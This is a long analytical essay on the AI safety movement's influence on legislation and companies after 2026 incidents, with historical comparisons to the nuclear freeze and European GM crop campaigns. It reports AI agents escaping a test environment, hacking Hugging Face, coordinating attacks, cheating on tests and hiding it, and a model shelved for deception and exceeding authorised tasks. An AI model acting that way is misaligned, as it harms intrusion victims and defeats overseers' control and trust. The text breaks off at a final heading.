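On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Some 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their own models had entered outside systems during tests.

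Sociologists would call this a political opportunity. It was unusual because it happened during a test for dangerous abilities, a kind of test that safety advocates had urged companies to run. Officials and campaigners quickly used it.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican | The AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the government power to order a shutdown |
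| 30 July | ControlAI, with over 125 British lawmakers | Official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat |
| August | A coalition of 15 states | More openness from OpenAI |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican | OpenAI's internal messages and the reasons for its decisions |
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | A court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers |
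| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs | Testimony on "rogue AI" |
| 16 November | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta | Court-ordered changes and the surrender of some profits |

The Kill Switch Act would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and carry fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Homeland Security could order a shutdown if, for example, a model evaded earlier orders or caused at least ten deaths. Rep. Ted Lieu's office cited the OpenAI hack as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical" in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), which included endorsements from ControlAI and other safety groups. ControlAI's Connor Leahy welcomed the bill but said more work was needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

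In London, the cause gained a second aim. Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's British campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that she also wanted serious investment in Britain's own AI. It is not obvious how building more AI at home would slow a race. She also complained that she had to scroll far down the news to find reports of the hack, so somebody had to explain why it mattered.

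Chatham House (2026), the London foreign policy institute, argued in March that governments should prepare for an AI crisis. It counted framing among the conditions that decide whether a crisis leads to better governance, because framing determines whether people see an isolated failure or a wider threat. After the July hack, the two sides disagreed about which it was. Hawley announced that he would investigate the hack together with "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He relied on warnings from Evan Hubinger and from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, about the chance that AI would kill everyone.

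Bonta took a narrower view and blamed only OpenAI, accusing it of deceiving the public about safety and creating a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem. This is a reasonable defence against being singled out, but it also supports the movement's diagnosis, since better conduct by one laboratory will not fix a problem common to all of them.

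### Movement or events?

The break-ins clearly changed the timing of the bill. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by August Lieu was arguing on television that the break-ins made it more urgent, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

But Washington had begun to act before July. In June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a draft law that dealt with catastrophic risks. Moran had proposed a federal system for reporting AI incidents that same month. The White House had also restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic over security fears. Politico describes lawmakers as already nervous about what the latest models could hack. This worry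 came more from the models' demonstrated abilities than from forecasts of extinction.

The movement's contribution is easier to see in who explained the events. Three of the witnesses at the September hearing came from organisations that study dangerous AI: METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, called the incidents "warning shots" and recommended independent tests throughout a model's development. Without these organisations, senators would still have held hearings about a hack, but would probably have treated it as a computer security matter. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested a remedy that owed little to the movement, strict liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of damage even if nobody can prove it was careless.

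Events and advocacy had not yet overcome the oldest objection, that China would not pause if America did. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, raised it at the hearing, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about losing ground. But Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts its own internet, would let AI agents operate without controls.

Lawmakers' attention is also a weak measure of influence. As of 3 August, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, showed one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images shared without consent. Congress had acted on a harm with identifiable victims, while its bills on catastrophic risk were still drafts or proposals.

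State laws are the best evidence that the movement itself can influence officials. California and New York adopted theirs in 2025, before any of the break-ins, and a group from the movement had sponsored California's. The laws are weaker than advocates first asked for, but legislators passed them without the pressure of an emergency.

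## How companies adopted AI safety, and the risk of co-optation

AI companies' safety promises are harder to judge than state laws, which are public and enforceable in court, because each company writes its promises, decides what they mean and can change them. The leading companies took up the movement's language before most governments did. The movement may have persuaded them, or they may have co-opted it without giving up anything they cared about.

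### Gamson's four outcomes

The sociologist William Gamson offered a way to tell persuasion from absorption in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, quotes Gamson's two tests. The first was whether a group's opponents came to accept it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". The second was whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or its aftermath. Combining the answers gives four possible outcomes.

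| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Full response | Co-optation |
| No acceptance | Pre-emption | Collapse |

A group is co-opted when the people it challenges accept it but give it no new advantages. For example, a landlord co-opts a tenants' group if he invites its head onto an advisory board and then raises the rents as planned.

Testing before release is the closest AI safety has come to a full response, because companies accept METR and the government institutes as legitimate examiners and now test their models for dangerous abilities. The Trump administration's policy is a case of pre-emption, in which an opponent gives a movement part of what it wants without ever recognising it. Officials removed "safety" from the American institute's name, but a year later the institute agreed to test more companies' models.

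The extinction statement of 2023 comes closest to co-optation. By signing it, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic accepted the movement's central warning, but the statement did not commit them to any action, and their companies went on competing. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had demanded a six-month pause in training, but no leading lab stopped and no government forced one to.

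These examples apply Gamson's outcomes to demands, though he applied them to groups. AI safety is too loose a collection of groups to have one outcome, and the institute whose demand for a pause collapsed in 2023 was working with a state governor three years later. Gamson himself made little use of the four outcomes and, according to Giugni, mostly analysed acceptance and new advantages separately. Giugni also reports critics' objections that one group's success could depend on another's and that a large share of the 53 groups were trade unions.

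Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, explain why later scholars dropped or modified his tests. The tests work well for a movement with one political goal, such as the vote for women. A movement with far-reaching aims can fail to achieve its programme and still win a great deal, so AI safety's other gains still count even without a worldwide halt to superintelligence. People can also benefit from changes that the movement did not cause. Amenta and colleagues rank gains highest when they give a group lasting leverage over later decisions.

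Another difficulty in applying the second test to AI safety is that the movement seeks to benefit everyone by lowering the risk of disaster, which nobody can observe directly. A workable substitute is to ask whether a company made a sacrifice, or accepted some outside control, that it would otherwise have avoided.

### What companies mean by safety

The companies' writing shows how their version of the frame differs from the movement's. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish about safety on their websites. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and kept 75 documents (38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages). They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text makes certain people's authority seem natural. Two of the researchers coded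 samples and refined their categories together, and one then coded the whole set.

They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among governments, civil society, users and themselves. Google, for instance, wanted users to avoid trusting a system's answers too much. The companies were vague about accountability, meaning who must answer for harm that has already happened. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, because the wrong rules might place blame unfairly or even reduce safety.

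The three companies put their own committees and thresholds at the centre of governance and welcomed regulation if it was narrow. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible" and feared that burdensome ones would discredit efforts to prevent catastrophe. All three described safety as a process that never ends. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that gradual release gives society time to adjust.

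These documents keep much of the movement's diagnosis, mentioning biological weapons and systems that deceive their makers, but they change the remedy. The pause letter called on developers to stop until they could show that their systems were safe, while OpenAI argues that people find out how safe a system is partly by using it. OpenAI's charter goes further and says that the company must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", an interpretation of the warning that gives a company a reason to build faster.

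Comparisons with other industries make the companies' practices look familiar. Anthropic likened its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. But public authorities can close a reactor, and they must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. When De and colleagues finished collecting documents, in July 2025, no American authority had comparable power over language models.

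The study by De and colleagues has limits as evidence of co-optation. They began from the view that safety includes inclusion, equitable access and accountability, so a reader with a narrower idea of safety would notice fewer omissions. They also had no comparison group, and the websites of drug companies or carmakers might distribute responsibility in a similar way. Some passages support more than one reading. Google wrote that leaving certain decisions about transformative AI to companies "would be undemocratic", which De and colleagues interpret as a way of keeping authority over all other decisions. Website text can't show whether a company keeps its promises, so evidence of co-optation has to come from what companies do.

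### How a company can absorb a movement

A company can absorb a movement by hiring its people, funding its research, writing its standards, using its vocabulary or inviting its members onto panels. A movement can influence a company through the same contacts, so the contacts alone don't prove that either has happened.

| Route | Evidence of absorption | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Safety staff do only what the product needs anyway and stop criticising the company | Safety staff can delay a release, and can criticise the company and stay |
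| Funding | Researchers drop questions that would embarrass the funder | Researchers publish findings that hurt the funder |
| Standards | Rules describe what companies already do | Rules require something that companies resisted |
| Vocabulary | The company relabels ordinary work as safety | The company reports safety results that make its product look worse |
| Panels | Members give advice that the company can ignore | Members can block a decision or publish their dissent |

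Nobody has gathered this evidence systematically, but some of it is public. Evan Hubinger was working at Anthropic when he warned about extinction, so a job there doesn't require silence about the risk. It is less clear what safety staff can stop. OpenAI said it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, but some of that work would also have made the model easier to sell.

Funding may become the most important of these routes. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI's value, is expected to become one of the field's largest funders in 2026. This money reduces the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving, but it will give people who study OpenAI's risks a financial interest in its success. It is too early to know whether grant recipients will avoid awkward questions about OpenAI.

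OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical decisions. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who has since left the committee. Anthropic went further with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to an October 2026 account in Fortune, the trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board and may not directly hold its stock. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, and the trust's power can be changed by amendment. The trust looks like a real outside control, but its strength will be uncertain until the trustees and the founders disagree about a decision with a lot of money at stake.

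### Writing the rules

Companies can also help write the rules that governments apply to them. Critics call the result regulatory capture, in which rules and public bodies come to serve the industry instead of the public. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts, of whom 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy, 10 named academic capture and 9 named information management. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some policy goals over others.

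For the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, researchers listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 published articles about the European Union's negotiations on its AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. Both studies are good evidence that companies have many ways to influence policy, but neither can show what the rules would have said without that influence. Articles about summits are also bound to focus on which executives attended.

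AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that governments' interest in existential risk ended up strengthening their ties to the technology industry. Most safety efforts were voluntary and led by companies, and Scale AI, a firm that sells data and testing services to AI developers, helped the British and American institutes with standards for validating models. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine how companies can use privacy tools, limits on bias, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques to influence the law. A company with such a tool can tell a regulator that it has already dealt with the problem. Evidence on whether the regulator then drops a legal duty or writes the tool into one would help test this argument.

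Andreessen's charge that safety rules would protect a cartel fits the theory of bootleggers and Baptists. The name comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drink, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell it illegally while the shops were shut. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The bootleggers would be the largest AI companies.

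Campaign spending is useful evidence about whether state AI laws mainly serve the large AI companies. Leading the Future, backed by investors in those companies, spent heavily against Alex Bores, a legislator who had written one of these laws. Investors would be unlikely to fund that campaign if the laws mainly served their companies. Anthropic's support for the other side fits the bootlegger story better, although the same laws apply to Anthropic. The written safety frameworks that California requires are a poor test of either view, because both the movement and the companies wanted them. Outside audits are a better test, because companies had not already promised them to everyone.

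Even a law that companies resist may do little good. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models two companies, one that develops a general AI model and one that adapts it for a particular use. If a legal minimum for safety spending is badly designed, the developer can spend less and rely on the adapter to meet the requirement, and the final product may be less safe than with no minimum. In the model, better-designed rules make the product safer and leave both companies better off. This result comes from game theory, not from observing companies, but it is a reason to be careful about counting a law as a new advantage as soon as it passes.

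### Safetywashing

The charge of "safetywashing", a word modelled on "greenwashing", is that companies present products or research as contributions to safety when they are not. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*, makes a version of this charge without using the word. He imagines an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons connected with sex or race. The system works as its makers intended and resists hackers, so they can call it safe. But it gives no reasons for its decisions, so the applicant cannot prove what happened. Deepak P fears that "AI safety" will give such systems a "veneer of safety", because the debate hardly mentions disclosing a system's code, its objectives or the grounds for each decision. Laws in California and New York have since required developers to publish safety frameworks, but this kind of openness would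 not help the applicant.

The AI safety label can also narrow the remedies that people consider. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, draws a parallel with the Truman administration's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans. Chen cites the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that officials defined this right as protection from "lawless violence". That definition made lawful police violence seem legitimate and left reformers arguing about procedure. Chen expects activists who accept the language of AI safety to get audits and risk reports but no way to challenge data collection or workers' declining power. Those in the movement who want to prohibit superintelligence have a similar reason to worry, since a company could pass every audit while building it.

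Ren and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower form of the charge in *Safetywashing*. They compared language models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general ability and found that many of the safety scores rose with general ability. A company could therefore present a gain in general ability as progress on safety. Its safety claims deserve more trust if they rest on measures that don't improve automatically with capability, or if acting on them costs the company money.

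### Costs that companies accepted

OpenAI paused some model training twice in 2026. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). In a larger pause from 20 September to 1 October, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

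When the work resumed, frontier training had no live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It added a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI has now built something like the off-switch in California's vetoed SB 1047 for its own training, but outsiders have no right to use it.

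In the same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A model with those faults is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have held it back even if there had been no AI safety movement. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

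The July break-ins may also have caused OpenAI's caution. Giugni describes a reanalysis of Gamson's data by Jack Goldstone, who concluded that broad national crises explained a group's success and that its organisation and tactics had no effect. On this view, the movement's long campaign for caution mattered less than the break-ins. The break-ins probably do explain why OpenAI acted when it did, but not why it already had alignment tests or why it treated failing them as a reason to hold back a release. Those practices came from research that the movement had promoted for years.

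Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain as self-interest. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

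Anthropic kept to its position at the risk of losing government business, as a company with a binding commitment would. But the two limits it wanted cover only what people do with AI, not AI that escapes human control or how fast Anthropic builds AI. The ruling may also discourage other developers from taking similar positions. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges in the majority accepted the argument that a company's ability to influence its own models is a security risk, but developers need that ability to make their models safer.

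Published safety policies are a more ordinary form of commitment. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that they contain firm promises to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards are missing. They also specify who decides and which documents those people must have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set levels of dangerous capability that trigger stricter safeguards.

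In autumn 2026, Anthropic also gave METR, an outside reviewer, access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its findings in November. It also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, which suggests that the company had not co-opted METR.

### Promises that gave way

Competition has weakened some of these policies. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without them. This has some logic, because one careful company may not reduce the overall danger if a careless one is already ahead, but it also lets a single reckless competitor lower everyone's standard. The conditional pause that Stop the AI Race demanded would instead have companies stop if their competitors did too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its own promise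 to stop.

Mengesha explains such retreats by arguing that a company that slows down bears the cost alone, while everyone, including its competitors, shares the benefit. Precise promises also reduce a company's room to bargain with regulators and rivals, which gives executives reason to keep them vague. He cites experiments based on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough between them to avert a disaster. When the players did not know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI developers are in much the same position, since they disagree about where the danger begins and can't tell how the others would respond.

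As a remedy, he proposes a public register where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, stating what would trigger action and what they would do. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. Today, a company that rewrites its safety policy may face criticism in the press and among its staff, but it does not forfeit a bond.

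Outside review has a similar weakness, because the company decides what the public can see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers speed up. That is a legitimate safety concern, but redaction would also suit a company that wanted to keep commercial secrets. METR saw the evidence, but readers have to take its opinion on trust.

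The assessment also contains the best evidence that safety-minded founders have sped up the race. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, is now among the companies moving fastest. OpenAI, which was also founded with safety as a main reason, said in the month of its long pause that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

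The safety-minded founders of AI companies could argue that other people would have built these systems anyway, with less care. Nobody can test that claim, because it is unknown how fast AI would have moved without them. But several companies with such founders now compete, and each can cite the others as its reason for not slowing down, which weakens the argument that a careful company should stay at the frontier. That argument made more sense when there was only one such company.

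### Where AI safety stands in Gamson's table

As of December 2026, the movement has had a different result for each of its main aims.

| Aim | Acceptance | New advantages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws on AI developers | Strong in several states and in Brussels, uneven in Washington | Published frameworks, incident reports, fines, and audits in Illinois from 2028 | Partial full response |
| Safer company practice | Strong for groups that test and advise, weak for groups that protest | Testing, delayed releases and short pauses, which the companies control | Between full response and co-optation |
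| A pause or prohibition | From some company heads, in words | None | Collapse in 2023, co-optation in 2026 |

Laws are the movement's most secure gain. Encode helped to sponsor California's SB 53, so legislators accepted a group from the movement as a partner, and the law gives the public information that companies could previously withhold. Incident reports and audits also come close to the lasting leverage that Amenta and colleagues value, because campaigners can use each report to argue for further laws. The response is only partial because the strongest proposed duties did not become law, and much will depend on how officials enforce the rest.

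Company practice is harder to classify as adoption or co-optation. The costs that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2026 are too large to dismiss as public relations. But each company can still change its policy, choose what reviewers may publish and decide when a pause is over. The movement's gains inside companies would be more secure if outsiders controlled one of those decisions.

The companies' choice of partners follows a pattern in Gamson's data. Other researchers reanalysed his 53 groups and found that those that did not try to displace their opponents did better. METR asks to examine a company's models and gets access, while PauseAI asks the company to stop making them.

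AI companies ignored the demand for a pause in 2023. By September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei were calling on governments to slow AI development, so the heads of two leading companies now accept the idea as legitimate, but no government has imposed a slowdown. OpenAI stopped frontier training for 11 days, but it did so in response to its own accident and decided alone when to resume. The stoppage still helps the campaign by making it harder to argue that a leading developer cannot stop.

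An executive who sincerely wanted governments to slow the industry would use the same words as one who expected them to do nothing, so political spending is better evidence of what each company wants. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave heavily to Leading the Future, while Anthropic backs its opponent, Public First. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but his donations still make support for a slowdown from OpenAI's chief executive look more like co-optation than the same support from Anthropic's chief executive.

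## What earlier technology movements suggest

Campaigners who want to slow AI often point to technologies that societies have held back. The pause letter of 2023, for example, mentioned human cloning. Such lists favour famous campaigns, which usually became famous by winning something or drawing enormous crowds. Campaigns that faded after a year or two leave few books behind, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the ones people remember. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked at six cases of protest against a technology. He warned that he had spent only two to four hours on each and had taken part in AI protests himself.

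A sounder use of history is to compare a few well-documented cases on the same features. Four features seem likely to matter for AI. People need less persuading when they can see the harm. An agreement is easier to reach when only a few companies or governments have to stop, and less risky for each of them when outsiders can check that everyone has stopped. If rival states want the technology for their security, a government may keep developing it regardless of what its citizens think. A movement that won without one of these features would show that the feature isn't always necessary, but a few cases can't prove which feature matters most.

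### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons unilaterally. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the halt also bound the Soviet Union. In April 1980 she and three peace organisations published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. The two arsenals were roughly equal, so a halt would leave neither side behind, and Forsberg argued that each country could check on the other with monitoring systems it already had. She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable* (1982), that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

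Meanwhile, activists in western Massachusetts had begun organising a ballot question on the same idea. One of them recalls in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that they first called it a moratorium but switched to "freeze" because it was a better term. In November 1980, voters in three state senate districts approved it by 59% to 41%. Ronald Reagan won the presidency the same day, and the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities he carried in those districts, Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

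Reagan's first year in office turned the nuclear freeze campaign from a local success into a national movement. His administration began a large nuclear build-up, and some of its members talked openly about fighting a limited nuclear war. The campaign tried to look as mainstream as possible and put its headquarters in St Louis, far from the East Coast peace groups. It won the support of the Roman Catholic Church, the main Protestant churches, 25 national unions and hundreds of other organisations, many of which had never taken a position on defence. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, the largest political rally the country had seen.

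That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and lost only in Arizona. The campaign's own count was 11.6 million votes to 7.9 million (Santese 2023, *The SDI*).

The freeze had less success in Congress. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983 it passed another by 278 to 149, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, but this one was weaker than Forsberg's proposal because it was not binding and left the superpowers to decide "when and how" to freeze. Opponents had also added a clause that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a reasonable time. Reagan called the final text "greatly improved" but still refused to support it (Reagan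 Library, 1983). A week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and in November the Senate rejected the freeze.

### Reagan's answer

The White House at first tried to discredit the campaign. Reagan told reporters in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped start it, although the FBI had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. His staff were more careful in private. Officials from several departments formed a group to counter the freeze, and Maar quotes a memo in which James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, warned that the administration would not "succeed in co-opting" much of the movement unless it adopted the movement's language. By then Reagan had begun to say in public that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he told people protesting against such a war, "I'm with you."

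On 23 March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against missiles. He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Santese interprets the speech partly as an attempt to take over the movement's goal and offer a different route to it. Reagan may have sincerely disliked nuclear weapons, so the speech was not necessarily just a tactic. Either way, campaigners had trouble organising people against a research project, because there were no missiles to count or bases to picket. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984, and pollsters then turned to missile defence.

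In November 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, whose party had put a nuclear freeze in its platform. Two other things had also hurt the freeze campaign. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made it harder to argue for trusting the Soviets, and journalists lost interest after that year. The campaign merged with an older peace group in 1987.

### Did the freeze campaign work?

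Wittner thinks the campaign was effective. By the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and deploying new nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals. He gives much of the credit to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who often met Western campaigners and said that his policy had absorbed antiwar groups' demands. Maar also considers the campaign effective but calls it "the victim of its own successes", since politicians could endorse the popular slogan of a freeze one week and vote for the MX missile the next.

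Others are more sceptical. In a review of Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, Griffith (2025) says that Freeman exaggerates the activists' influence on arms control. Reagan's negotiators never wanted a freeze. They stationed hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe and then traded them away in a 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missile on both sides. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) finds that the protests changed how the administration justified its policies. Reagan's officials reworked "strategic stability", a balance in which neither side gains by striking first, to defend policies they already preferred. According to *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), a review of William Knoblauch's book, Knoblauch does not think that protest forced Reagan to act, but he does not consider it useless either.

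Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, offers a way to reconcile much of this by separating the decision to negotiate from the content of the negotiations. Reagan's officials had meant to put off talks with the Soviets until they had modernised the American arsenal, but pressure from the freeze movement led them to start earlier and hurry to prepare proposals. Once talks began, protest had little influence on the details. Knopf's statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks on strategic weapons.

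Knopf marched for the freeze as a student, so he had reason to hope for this result. But Griffith's evidence is compatible with it, because most of Griffith's objections concern what the treaties contained. The campaign probably brought the talks forward but had little influence on their outcome.

### Genetically modified crops

In Europe, opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists alter in the laboratory, never drew a crowd like the one in New York, but they got much of what they asked for. Harrison's *Go Mobilize* (2023) makes the fullest comparison with AI, and is based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six expert historians.

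In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what genetic modification was. In March 1996 the first GM crops arrived in Europe during the outbreak of mad cow disease, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. These events made people uneasy about what science and industry were doing to food and animals, though none of them showed that GM food was dangerous, and newspapers began to write about "Frankenfoods". Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

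Activists took advantage of this with small, theatrical protests. Some occupied the headquarters of Monsanto, the best-known GM seed company, dressed as superheroes, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. Some destroyed fields of experimental crops, which made trials more expensive because companies had to hire guards. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

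In 1997 several governments banned genetically modified (GM) crops that the European Union had approved. Friends of the Earth then pressured supermarkets. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other major chains had followed by the spring of 1999. That June five governments refused to approve any new GM products, which stopped approvals across the union until 2002. Strict labelling rules followed. In 2018 European farmers grew roughly 100,000 hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million.

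### Why Europe and not the United States

Comparing Europe with the United States is more informative than comparing GM crops with nuclear weapons, because the technology and many of the companies were the same in both places. Harrison attributes the different outcomes mainly to political institutions. National governments in Europe could ban a crop, and a few strict ones could block approval for all of them. Several of these governments included Green parties, which already agreed with the protesters. In the United States, federal agencies made the decisions, and activists had fewer places to apply pressure. Harrison cites a study that found corporate and citizen lobbyists both succeeded about 60% of the time in Europe, whereas in the United States corporations succeeded 89% of the time and citizens' groups 40%.

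In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman looks instead at the structure of the industry. She argues that scholars of social movements pay close attention to governments as targets but too little attention to the industries that movements attack. Supermarkets, for example, sold GM food but had no stake in the technology, and they could replace GM ingredients at little cost to keep worried customers. Shoppers also gave up little by avoiding GM food, since it was only slightly cheaper.

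Some scholars think culture mattered more, because Europeans attached moral value to traditional food and farming, which gave the protesters an audience. Harrison is wary of treating caution as a fixed European trait, since American regulators were stricter on various hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. Culture may explain why the message was popular in Europe, but popular messages often fail to become policy, and the national bans better explain why this one did.

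The protests also affected companies internally. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German pharmaceutical firms, found that outside criticism weakened the managers who championed biotechnology, divided senior staff and made investment look less certain. Some firms moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany. Schurman and Munro report in *Fighting for the Future of Food* that in the late 1990s several of the world's largest companies cut their investment in agriculture, kept only a few crops or sold their agricultural businesses.

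This large victory may not be permanent. In 2007 *Consumer Activism, EU Institutions and Global Markets* described it as a rare achievement that depended on peculiar circumstances, and predicted that changes in world farm markets would make it harder to defend. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament and the member states adopted looser rules for plants produced with newer gene-editing methods (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). Regulators will treat a plant as conventional if it has only a few changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the old rules. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or make their own insecticide also stay under the old rules, at the Parliament's request, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

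Supporters of change also borrowed environmentalists' arguments. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) recommends the new plants because they resist pests and drought and need fewer pesticides. The old rules had singled out a method of production, which became harder to justify when a new method could produce plants that looked the same as conventional ones.

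### Movements that industry absorbed

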